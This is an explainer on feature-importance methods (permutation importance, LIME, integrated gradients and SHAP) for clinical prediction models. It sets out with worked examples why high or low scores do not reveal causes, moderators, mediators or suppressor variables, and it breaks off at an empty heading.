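# Feature importance and mechanism in deep learning models for clinical prediction

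## What does a clinical prediction model learn, and what is a mechanism?

A clinical prediction model is a function that turns a patient's recorded variables into an estimated probability or value of an outcome. Some models are diagnostic and estimate whether a condition is already present, such as a hip fracture on a radiograph. Others are prognostic, such as SCORE2, a European model that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol. Researchers now also build such models with deep learning, which can combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can follow by looking at the model's parameters. They usually explain the result with feature importance, a number given to each feature (input variable) for its share in the model's output or accuracy. Clinicians often also want to know which patients a treatment will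 help, or how a risk factor causes harm. Whether they can find this out from importance scores depends first on what the model has learned.

Developers train a clinical prediction model on records of patients whose outcomes they know. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions are as close as possible to those outcomes across the whole dataset. If training goes well, the model approximates f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome Y among patients with the same recorded values x. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) points out that this procedure needs no knowledge of causes.

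For a long time the function was usually a regression equation. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A feature's contribution to the sum doesn't depend on the values of the other features. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Sheu, 2020), a review for psychiatric researchers, describes logistic regression as a neural network with only an input and an output. A deep network adds one or more hidden layers between them. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and passes it through a nonlinear function, so the whole network is a function built from simpler ones.

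Suppose, for example, that a hidden unit outputs max(0, age score + lactate score − 3), where lactate is a blood marker of severe illness. For a patient with an age score of 0, raising the lactate score from 1 to 2 leaves the unit at 0. For a patient with an age score of 2, the same rise lifts the unit from 0 to 1. This is an interaction, a part of the model's output that cannot be written as a sum of separate effects of single features. An analyst can always add a product of two features to a regression, so *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) goes somewhat too far in describing such patterns as invisible to standard techniques. But the analyst has to choose the product, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 triples, whereas a network finds useful combinations during training.

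### Prediction and explanation

Carriero and colleagues use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing data, predicting outcomes and explaining them. A predictive model succeeds if its estimates are accurate for future patients. An explanation, in Shmueli's sense, concerns cause and effect, and we must be able to use it to answer "what if" questions, such as how a patient's risk would change if the patient stopped smoking. SCORE2 can return a lower number when someone changes "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the input. That number is the estimated risk for people who resemble the patient but do not smoke, which may differ from this patient's risk after quitting.

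Medical writing often blurs prediction and causation. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, cite a systematic review of diabetes research in which 61% of the studies labeled as prediction reported only associations. They propose reserving "predictor" for a feature that has proved its predictive value on new data, and "causal factor" for one whose effect a controlled experiment has established. A marker can predict a disease well without causing it, and a cause of a disease can be poor at predicting which individuals will get it.

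### Moderation, mediation and confounding

Analysts who want to reason about causes usually start with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The diagram shows the analyst's assumptions, including those made by leaving an arrow out. A missing arrow is often the stronger assumption because it rules out any direct effect.

*Moderation*, which epidemiologists also call effect modification, means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. A well-known case is in the RECOVERY Collaborative Group's *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*. The group randomly assigned patients to the steroid dexamethasone or to usual care and counted deaths over 28 days.

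| Respiratory support at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |

The drug was associated with 12 fewer deaths per 100 ventilated patients and 3 fewer per 100 patients on oxygen. Among patients without respiratory support, it showed no benefit and perhaps some harm, though the interval is too wide to be sure of harm. The pattern holds whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. Respiratory support is probably a proxy for how sick the lungs are, and a variable can identify the patients who benefit without being the reason they benefit.

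*Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus study on randomized trials, defines a moderator as a characteristic, measured before treatment, that interacts with the treatment. A variable can predict a worse outcome without being a moderator, as age would if older patients died more often but benefited just as much from a drug. A standard causal diagram would have arrows to death from both dexamethasone and lung disease, but it would not show that the effect of one depends on the other.

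In *mediation*, one variable affects the outcome by changing a second variable, the mediator, which in turn affects the outcome. For example, excess weight raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure damages the arteries of the heart. The diagram has an arrow from body-mass index to blood pressure and another from blood pressure to heart disease. A third arrow runs straight from body-mass index to heart disease and represents every other route. The effect along the two-step path is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. *Metabolic mediators of the effects of body-mass index, overweight, and obesity* pooled 97 cohorts with 1.8 million participants to estimate how much of the effect of weight on heart disease and stroke passes through blood pressure, cholesterol and glucose.

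The simplest calculation, which MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in *Mediation Analysis*, set out, needs two equations, one for the mediator M and one for the outcome Y:

M = constant + a·X + error

Y = constant + c′·X + b·M + error

The indirect effect of X is a × b and the direct effect is c′. In a hypothetical example, one extra unit of body-mass index raises blood pressure by 1 point (a), each point of blood pressure adds 0.2 percentage points of risk (b), and the extra unit of body-mass index adds 0.1 percentage points by other routes (c′). The indirect effect is then 0.2 percentage points and the total effect is 0.3 percentage points.

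A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, diabetes leads doctors to prescribe insulin and also damages the kidneys. In a causal diagram, arrows run from diabetes to insulin and to kidney disease, but not between insulin and kidney disease. Patients on insulin will therefore have more kidney disease than other patients, but stopping their insulin would not protect their kidneys.

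Carriero and colleagues built these structures into a simulation to test what a good prediction model would learn from them. Smoking caused hypertension, which caused kidney disease; diabetes caused both kidney disease and insulin prescription; and older age raised the risk of kidney disease. They trained the model on 20,000 hospitalized patients, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin as predictors but leaving out diabetes. On 100,000 new patients, the model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that if it were given one patient with the disease and one without, it would rank them correctly 80% of the time. They then computed SHAP values, a common kind of importance score. Insulin had the strongest association with kidney disease, even though it did not cause it. Smoking was a cause but ranked last, because hypertension already carried its information. Older age appeared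 to lower the risk because age and kidney disease each make hospitalization more likely, so a younger inpatient is more likely to have been admitted for kidney disease.

The model made no error in learning these patterns, since each was present in the data and helped it predict. An invented dataset with four features cannot show how often real models learn patterns that don't match the causes, but it does show that good accuracy is no evidence of a match.

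### Three things called mechanism

Authors use the word "mechanism" for at least three things, which makes much of this difficulty hard to see. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) presents feature importance and partial dependence (a curve of the model's average prediction as one feature varies) as ways to understand the "AI's mechanism". These tools describe how the fitted model's output changes when its inputs change.

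Sheu writes that people call deep networks black boxes because humans cannot understand the mechanisms by which the networks reach decisions. "Mechanism" here means the computation inside the network, which involves its weights, its hidden units and the intermediate values they pass on. Two networks can produce the same output for every patient but compute it differently, so knowing which output a network gives for each input is not enough to determine how it computes that output.

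"Mechanism" can also mean the disease process, which occurs in the patient's body whether or not anyone builds a model. Sheu uses the word in this sense too, hoping that interpreting a network trained on brain images might reveal the underlying biology. Treatment researchers sometimes use it more strictly. *Inside the Clockwork of the ECHO Factorial Trial*, on a program to prevent emotional problems in children, treats a mediator as pointing to a process of change and reserves "mechanism" for the tested process itself.

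### An exact reading or a close fit

Zaboski and Bednarek (2025) report in *Precision Psychiatry for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* that up to half of patients with the disorder do not reach remission on standard treatment, and that guidelines offer little help in predicting who will. Deep learning looks attractive for making this prediction. In one study they review, a network used brain-wave recordings to predict with 80% accuracy which patients would respond to magnetic stimulation.

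In their account of the tradeoff, a linear model can only approximate an illness this varied, but researchers can interpret the model exactly. For example, they can look at the estimate for an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, in a randomized trial and conclude that the drug probably works. A deep network captures complex, nonlinear relationships and predicts better, but it allows only approximate interpretations of the underlying mechanisms.

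Much of this is true. A coefficient fully describes what a linear model does with a feature, while a post hoc explanation (one computed after training, without changing the model) simplifies the model. According to Carriero and colleagues, it may lose the interactions that justified using a complex model. Still, the contrast is overstated. Zaboski and Bednarek write that deep models "fit the data exactly", but a model that did so would have memorized noise, a danger they explain elsewhere in the review. They also report that nobody had yet clinically validated the models for this disorder on external data. A model that fits a research sample more closely may not make better predictions for new patients.

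In the SSRI example, randomization allows researchers to conclude that the drug works, and the model's linearity has little to do with it. A network trained on the same trial could support the same conclusion if researchers compared its predictions with and without the drug. Without randomization, the drug's linear coefficient would measure only an association. Even within the trial, randomization supports a causal reading only of the drug's coefficient. Age and initial severity were not randomized, and epidemiologists call the habit of reading all the coefficients as causal effects the "Table 2 fallacy". Carriero and colleagues note that the assumptions needed for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable in a model. A linear model's coefficients therefore describe the fitted function exactly, but using them to draw conclusions about the disease process requires causal assumptions,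 just as it does with a complex model.

Simple models can also be hard to interpret. Sheu doubts that a linear regression with thousands of dimensions is still interpretable, and *xMICD* (2026), a paper on representing diagnosis codes, adds that even a small regression is hard to interpret when its features have no clear meaning.

### What the fitted function can contain

If someone could read the whole fitted function of a deep network without approximation, moderation could appear in it. Suppose a model takes treatment and respiratory support as inputs. One can compute the predicted risk with the drug minus the predicted risk without it, first for ventilated patients and then for the others. If the two differences are unequal, the function contains an interaction. In data from a randomized trial, that interaction estimates how respiratory support moderates the drug's effect. In ordinary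 hospital records, it may instead reflect prescribing habits, because doctors choose whom to treat and may choose differently for ventilated patients. The interaction is then only a candidate for moderation of a treatment effect, and it needs causal support before anyone calls it that.

A prediction function alone doesn't show mediation, where one predictor affects the outcome through another. For example, a model might predict kidney disease from smoking and hypertension, with an output that depends only on hypertension. Smoking may harm the kidneys only by causing hypertension. Or stress may lead people to smoke and also cause hypertension, while smoking itself doesn't harm the kidneys. The best possible prediction function is the same in both cases, but quitting smoking would prevent kidney disease only in the first.

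A prediction model corresponds to only one of MacKinnon and colleagues' two equations, the one for the outcome. In the body-mass example, one could recover from it the direct effect of 0.1 and the effect of 0.2 for each point of blood pressure. The effect of body-mass index on blood pressure, a, is in the other equation. The total effect of an extra unit of body-mass index would be 0.1 if a were 0 and 0.5 if a were 2. The outcome equation would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the total effect.

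An analyst could fit the missing equation to the same records and find that weight and blood pressure correlate, but this would not show which causes the other or whether something else causes both. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) describes mediation and confounding as "identical statistically" and different only on conceptual grounds. In both, the analyst adds a third variable and measures how much the original relationship changes. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the order of events in time, biological knowledge, or a pair of experiments in which researchers randomize first the suspected cause and then the suspected mediator. Medicine has much of this knowledge for weight and blood pressure, but Carriero and colleagues observe that for most clinical models with many variables, a diagram of how all the variables affect one another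 is rarely available.

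## How are feature-importance scores calculated?

An analyst can compute importance scores from a trained model and a table of patient records, without a causal diagram, which helps explain why the scores are so common in medical papers. Permutation importance gives global scores, which cover a whole dataset. LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP give local scores, which cover the prediction for one patient, though analysts often average SHAP values across patients to produce a global ranking.

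### Permutation importance

To measure how much a model relies on lactate, an analyst computes the model's average error on a set of patients with known outcomes. The analyst then shuffles the lactate column, so each patient keeps their age, blood pressure and outcome but receives another patient's lactate value, and runs the same model again. Shuffling leaves the distribution of lactate unchanged but removes its connection with the outcome.

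Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the score as a ratio:

importance = average error after shuffling / average error before shuffling

If shuffling a feature raises the error from 0.10 to 0.15, the score is 1.5. A score of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error. Scores below 1 can occur when a model has a relationship backwards, for example if it treats a sign of lower risk as a sign of higher risk. Some programs report the difference between the two errors instead of their ratio.

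The score measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, but not the direction of the feature's effect. Lactate, for example, would get the same score whether high values raised or lowered the predicted risk. Fisher and colleagues prefer the term "model reliance", which makes clear that the score describes one prediction model. Another model with nearly the same accuracy may rely on different features.

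### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates a complicated model near one patient with a small linear model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Create many variations of the patient's record, often several thousand, by altering its features.
2. Run the complicated model on each variation.
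3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real patient.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using these weights and keeping only a few features.

The linear model g minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all variations z, where f is the complicated model and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight given to each variation. D is the variation's distance from the patient, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The coefficients for sneezing and headache support the prediction, and the one for the absence of fatigue counts against it.

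A LIME explanation depends on the kernel width σ, the number of features kept and the random variations of the input. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warn that different samples can produce materially different explanations of the same prediction, which limits LIME's use in high-stakes decisions. *Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction* describes the common precaution of fixing the random seed. This makes the output repeatable but doesn't show whether another seed would have changed the explanation.

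Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model f curves sharply even close to the patient, there may be no faithful linear approximation. An analyst can at least measure how well the linear approximation g fits f on the variations and report the fit next to the weights.

### Integrated gradients

One way to score a feature is to multiply its value by its gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as that feature changes slightly. Deep-learning software already computes gradients during training, so this score is easy to calculate, but it can be too high or too low. It is too high for the hidden unit from the previous section, max(0, age score + lactate score − 3), when a patient has an age score of 1 and a lactate score of 3. The unit outputs 1 and both gradients are 1, so the products are 1 and 3, which add up to 4 although the output is only 1. The score can be too low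 when a risk curve has leveled off, because the gradient there is 0. The score is then also 0, even for a feature that raised the risk to that level.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by comparing the patient with a baseline input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the patient x, averages each gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

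score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the hidden unit stays at 0 for the first three quarters of the path. Over the last quarter both gradients are 1, so each averages 0.25 over the whole path. Age gets an importance score of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and lactate gets 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The importance scores add up to 1, which equals the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 runs of the network.

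Each score is relative to a baseline input, which the analyst has to choose. For photographs, a black image is a natural baseline. Medical records have no obvious equivalent, because a record of all zeros would include impossible values, such as a lactate of zero in a living patient. An average patient and a healthy patient are both defensible baselines, but they can lead to different scores.

### SHAP

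*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is one patient's prediction. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the patient's features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Because the size of a change can depend on which features have already been revealed, SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

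Suppose that a model's expected risk of death is 0.10 with nothing known about a patient, 0.30 if only the high lactate is known, 0.16 if only the old age is known, and 0.50 if both are known. Two features allow two orders:

| Order of revealing | Change due to lactate | Change due to age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Age, then lactate | 0.50 − 0.16 = 0.34 | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
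| Average (SHAP value) | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The two SHAP values sum to 0.40, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.50. Lactate alone adds 0.20 and age alone adds 0.06. The remaining 0.14 appears only when both are present, and the averaging splits it equally between them. Lactate's SHAP value of 0.27 therefore includes 0.07 from the combination, but the single number doesn't show this. An extension called SHAP interaction values reports that part separately.

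For M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half.

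The Shapley value is attractive mainly because it is the only way to divide up a total that satisfies a set of classical axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists them. Two features that add the same amount to every set must receive equal shares (symmetry). A feature that adds nothing to any set must receive zero (dummy). If a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's share of it must be the sum of its shares of those two (additivity).

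Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from slightly different requirements. The scores must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), and a missing feature must get a score of zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of which other features are known, that feature's score must not decrease (consistency).

SHAP still depends on the analyst's choices, despite these proofs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the uniqueness result holds only after the analyst has chosen v, the rule for computing a prediction from partial information. Other reasonable axioms also give different scores. For the patient with an age score of 1 and a lactate score of 3, integrated gradients gave 0.25 to age and 0.75 to lactate. The Shapley formula with the same baseline gives 0.5 to each, because neither score alone raises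 the unit's output above 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". In a linear model with an average patient as the baseline, integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP both return the feature's weight times its distance from the average.

The computation needed for exact scores grows quickly, because each new feature doubles the number of feature sets, and 20 features form more than a million. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates all the scores at once with a weighted linear regression. It is essentially LIME with weights that reproduce the Shapley formula. Deep SHAP passes approximate scores backwards through the layers of a neural network. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a fast version of SHAP for models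 built from many decision trees, the models that clinical researchers most often explain.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Most models need a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires filling in the features outside S. *Marginal SHAP* takes these values from randomly chosen patients, regardless of their values for the features in S. *Conditional SHAP* takes them from patients whose values for the features in S are similar to this patient's. The two methods agree if the features are independent, but clinical features rarely are.

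Laboratories calculate eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, from creatinine, which is measured in a blood test. In a simplified example, each value fully determines the other, and a model uses only creatinine. The model's expected risk is 0.10 when neither value is known and 0.30 for a patient with high creatinine. Marginal SHAP gives creatinine 0.20 and eGFR zero, because changing eGFR alone never changes the output. In conditional SHAP, a low eGFR implies a high creatinine, so whichever value is added first raises the expected risk to 0.30, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.10, even though the model ignores eGFR.

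Marginal SHAP is better for finding out which inputs a model uses, and conditional SHAP is better for finding out which recorded facts carry information about its prediction. Kumar and colleagues argue that both have serious problems. Marginal SHAP runs the model on impossible patients, such as one with high creatinine and a normal eGFR. No such patients appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be meaningless, but it still affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic records but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that Kernel SHAP made the models look fair.

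Conditional SHAP avoids evaluating the model on impossible patients, but the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on one another for every set S. The scores also depend on which columns the analyst counts as separate features. Kumar and colleagues show this algebraically with a duplicated feature, and their formulas apply to the lactate example. Suppose the dataset contains the same lactate measurement twice. The model's predictions stay the same, but conditional SHAP now gives about 0.12 to each copy of lactate and 0.15 to age, which moves age from second place to first. Asymmetric and causal Shapley values handle such cases by using causal knowledge, which the analyst must supply.

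The "SHAP values" reported in a paper may be conditional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations but assume independent features to make the calculation practical, so Kernel SHAP in effect computes marginal values. According to Kumar and colleagues, the original tree method estimates conditional values from the training patients who reach each branch, while a later "interventional" version computes marginal ones. Wang and colleagues note that SHAP may divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and eGFR. Readers can interpret the division only if they know which version of SHAP the analyst used and which of the two features the model relies on.

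### From one patient to a ranking

A *waterfall plot* displays the SHAP values for one patient. It starts at the average prediction, adds a bar to the right or left for each feature and ends at the patient's own prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, includes a plot for a heart patient in which the type of chest pain contributes −0.15 and the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram contributes +0.14. All the contributions sum to −0.19, which the tutorial translates into a risk about 36% lower than that of the "average" patient. The starting point must therefore be about 0.53 and the patient's predicted risk about 0.34. The comparison is actually with the average of all predictions, which in a nonlinear model generally differs from the prediction for a patient with average values.

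To get a global ranking, analysts average the absolute SHAP values of each feature across all patients. They use absolute values because positive and negative values would otherwise largely cancel out. The average doesn't show how the values are distributed, so a feature that matters a lot for a few patients can rank no higher than one that matters slightly for everyone. For example, a feature that shifts the predicted risk by 0.30 in one patient out of ten, and not at all in the others, scores 0.03, the same as a feature that shifts every patient's risk by 0.03.

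A *beeswarm plot* shows the SHAP values for individual patients. Each feature has a row, and each dot in the row is a patient, positioned horizontally by SHAP value. Color usually marks whether the patient's value for that feature is high or low. A long, thin tail of dots means that the feature strongly affects the prediction for only a few patients.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, used these tools on a model that predicts live birth after fertility treatment. They trained it on 5,441 treatment cycles and computed SHAP values for another 2,332. The woman's age had the highest mean absolute SHAP value (0.494), followed by embryo quality (0.451). These values are probably on the log-odds scale, a transformed version of probability, because models of this type normally add up contributions on that scale. They can't be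 changes in probability, since individual values for age went as low as −2.72 and a probability can't change by more than 1.

The order was different when features were ranked by gain, which measures how much a feature's branches improve a tree model's fit during training. Embryo quality ranked first and age third. Fu and colleagues suggest that embryo quality separates patients well at the population level, while age matters more for variation between individuals. But they computed gain on an earlier model with more candidate features, so the two rankings come from different models as well as different measures.

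They also plotted each patient's age against its SHAP value, which produces a *dependence plot*. The average contribution was +0.02 at age 37, −0.51 at 40 and −2.33 at 45. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that if SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, the model's prediction for one patient would not necessarily rise by that amount with age. The SHAP values of other features may also depend on age and can offset the change. The curve gives the exact change in the prediction only if the model is additive, meaning it has no interactions.

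### How medical papers use the scores

Four reviews from 2026 give an idea of how common these methods are. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues) covered models for intensive-care patients with sepsis. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues) covered surgical risk models published up to June 2023. The other two, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, covered palliative care and chronic kidney disease.

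| Review | Studies | Studies with explanations | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazza and colleagues (sepsis) | 75 | 64 (85%) | SHAP most often, then importance rankings |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 121 | 61 (50%) | Importance rankings 45, SHAP 9, LIME 1 |
| Dong and colleagues (surgery) | 190 | 56 (29%) | SHAP 26, tree-based scores 16, regression coefficients 10, perturbation methods such as permutation 3 |
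| *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* | 169 | 16 (9%) | SHAP 7, including 2 with LIME |

Few of these explanations concern deep learning. Among the sepsis studies, 44 relied mainly on boosted decision trees and 6 on deep networks. Three of the surgical studies explained a deep network, and one of these used integrated gradients to score each feature at each point in time. Mazza and colleagues also report that most explanations in their field were global rankings, and that few studies connected the explanations to a decision about a patient.

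Researchers also tend to pick one method without checking whether another gives similar results. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and permutation importance and found a rank correlation of at most 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some disagreement is expected, because permutation importance measures a loss of accuracy, LIME fits a local slope, and SHAP divides a prediction's difference from the average among the features. But with a correlation this close to zero, which features ranked highest depended largely on the choice of method.

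Papers differ widely in what they conclude from the scores. In *Predicting in-hospital mortality in ICU patients with lymphoma using machine learning models*, Xu, Tu and colleagues (2025) write that SHAP values "reveal complex interactions among variables" and that their analysis validated the key variables. But ordinary SHAP values merge interactions into the scores of single features, as the lactate example shows. The validation is also weaker than it sounds, because SHAP would have ranked any eight variables used to build the model. A regression method had already selected these eight from the same dataset.

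Xu and colleagues derive bedside actions from waterfall plots, such as an urgent kidney consultation when blood urea nitrogen is high. That may be good advice, but it rests on what doctors know about kidney failure. The SHAP value shows only that high blood urea nitrogen raised the model's risk estimate. *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification* uses dependence plots to show "interaction effects" between each feature and the predicted risk, although an interaction is between two features. A dependence plot can suggest an interaction if patients with the same value of a feature have very different SHAP values for it.

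In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) explicitly reject causal readings of feature importance. They write that important features may reflect confounding or flaws in the data, and that judging causes requires separate methods. They also recommend repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets to see whether the ranking holds. This is a useful check for instability, but it doesn't rule out confounding, because a confounded association can also be stable.

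*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain hemorrhage, treats its SHAP results as hypotheses. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of a severe gallbladder disease, similarly cautions against calling low potassium or sodium a newly discovered risk factor. SHAP ranked it as an important predictor in one study, where 87.7% of patients with the disease had it, compared with 48.1% of the others. Low levels might result from the severity of the illness, earlier treatment or the timing of the blood test, and the SHAP value would be the same in each case.

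## What does a high score say about a variable?

A high importance score doesn't prove that a variable causes the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that it doesn't show that the variable is related to the outcome either, though many readers assume it does. If the paper is right, a high score for low potassium in a model that predicts gangrenous cholecystitis isn't enough to conclude that the two are associated.

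Haufe and colleagues define a minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*. A scoring method has this property if every feature with a score clearly different from zero is statistically associated with the outcome, so that knowing the feature alone would change our estimate of the outcome. The association may be due entirely to confounding. They consider the property necessary for using scores to discover risk factors, to choose what to treat, or to check a model against medical knowledge, but most of the popular methods lack it.

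### Suppressor variables

Their simplest counterexample has an outcome Y and a feature X2 that is independent of Y. The other feature is a measurement that mixes the two:

X1 = Y − X2

Adding X2 to both sides gives Y = X1 + X2, so the best model gives both features a weight of 1 and makes no errors. X2 is useless for predicting Y by itself, but without it the model would have only X1, a noisy version of Y. A feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature is called a *suppressor variable*.

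Haufe and colleagues give a medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to interpret a reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal systolic pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, that the disease adds 15 points, and that half of the people at every age have the disease. A reading of 135 is then normal at age 70 and a sign of disease at age 40. This model classifies everyone correctly, with 1 meaning disease and 0 meaning no disease:

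prediction = (pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age) / 15

If the average age is 55, the average pressure is 135. Both patients have this pressure, so marginal SHAP gives pressure a score of 0 for each of them. Age gets −0.5 for the 70-year-old and +0.5 for the 40-year-old. These scores account for the whole difference between the average prediction of 0.5 and the predictions of 0 and 1 for the two patients. A waterfall plot would show a bar only for age. A doctor might conclude that younger people are at greater risk, although the disease is equally common at every age.

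### Which methods give credit to suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that common methods give in a similar example. One feature contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise that correlates with the first feature's noise. The best model is linear, with weights in the ratio

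1 : −c × s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large. That comparison depends on the units of the features. Permutation importance, for example, always ranks the informative feature first here, but it still gives the suppressor a positive score.

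The following methods all give credit to the suppressor in this example:

- gradients, integrated gradients and LIME
- marginal and conditional SHAP
- permutation importance and partial dependence curves
- counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would change the output.

An earlier simulation benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

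A few methods correctly give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the blood-pressure example, age doesn't correlate with the prediction, so its score is zero. But Pattern measures something different from SHAP, and it can give a high score to a feature the model ignores if that feature correlates with one the model uses.

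Researchers often check scores for "faithfulness" with a deletion test, in which they remove or scramble the features with the highest scores and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They take a large loss as evidence that the scores were right. The test can't identify a suppressor, because removing one makes predictions worse. In the example Y = X1 + X2, shuffling X2 produces an average squared error of twice the variance of X2. Shuffling X1 produces an error of twice the variance of X1, and the variance of X1 is the variance of Y plus that of X2. If Y has a variance of 1 and X2 has a variance of 9, the errors are 18 for X2 and 20 for X1, so the two features look almost equally important. Retraining the model without X2 doesn't solve the problem, because the new model would have only the blurred measurement, X1.

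### What the model uses

One could reply that the scores are correct because they describe the model, which does use age. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, agrees that explanation methods are meant for examining a model, not for drawing conclusions about the world. As descriptions of the model, the scores can help a developer decide which inputs to drop, or a hospital decide which entries must be accurate. In the blood-pressure example, an incorrect age would produce an incorrect prediction.

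But "using" a feature can mean more than one thing. As a healthy person in the example ages, their blood pressure rises by half a point a year, but the age term in the formula cancels this rise and the prediction stays at 0. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same can happen with a protected attribute such as sex or race. A high score may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature. An auditor can't tell which without knowing how the features are related in the data.

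The statistical association property also wrongly excludes features that matter only through an interaction. If a drug saved as many patients of one type as it killed of another, treatment would have no overall association with survival. A high score for treatment would violate the property, but a score of zero would be worse. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear model and left interactions to future work. A high score for an unassociated feature may therefore reflect a suppressor or an interaction, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

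A low score is no more conclusive than a high one. Vowels simulated 10,000 records with eight predictors and an outcome. One predictor caused the outcome through a mediator and had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. A linear regression, a random forest and a neural network given all eight predictors assigned this one little or no importance. The random forest assigned almost all the importance to a variable that was a consequence of the outcome. In the regression and the neural network, the causal predictor became important only after Vowels removed both that consequence and the mediator. The same effect put smoking last in Carriero and colleagues' simulation.

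### Impossibility theorems

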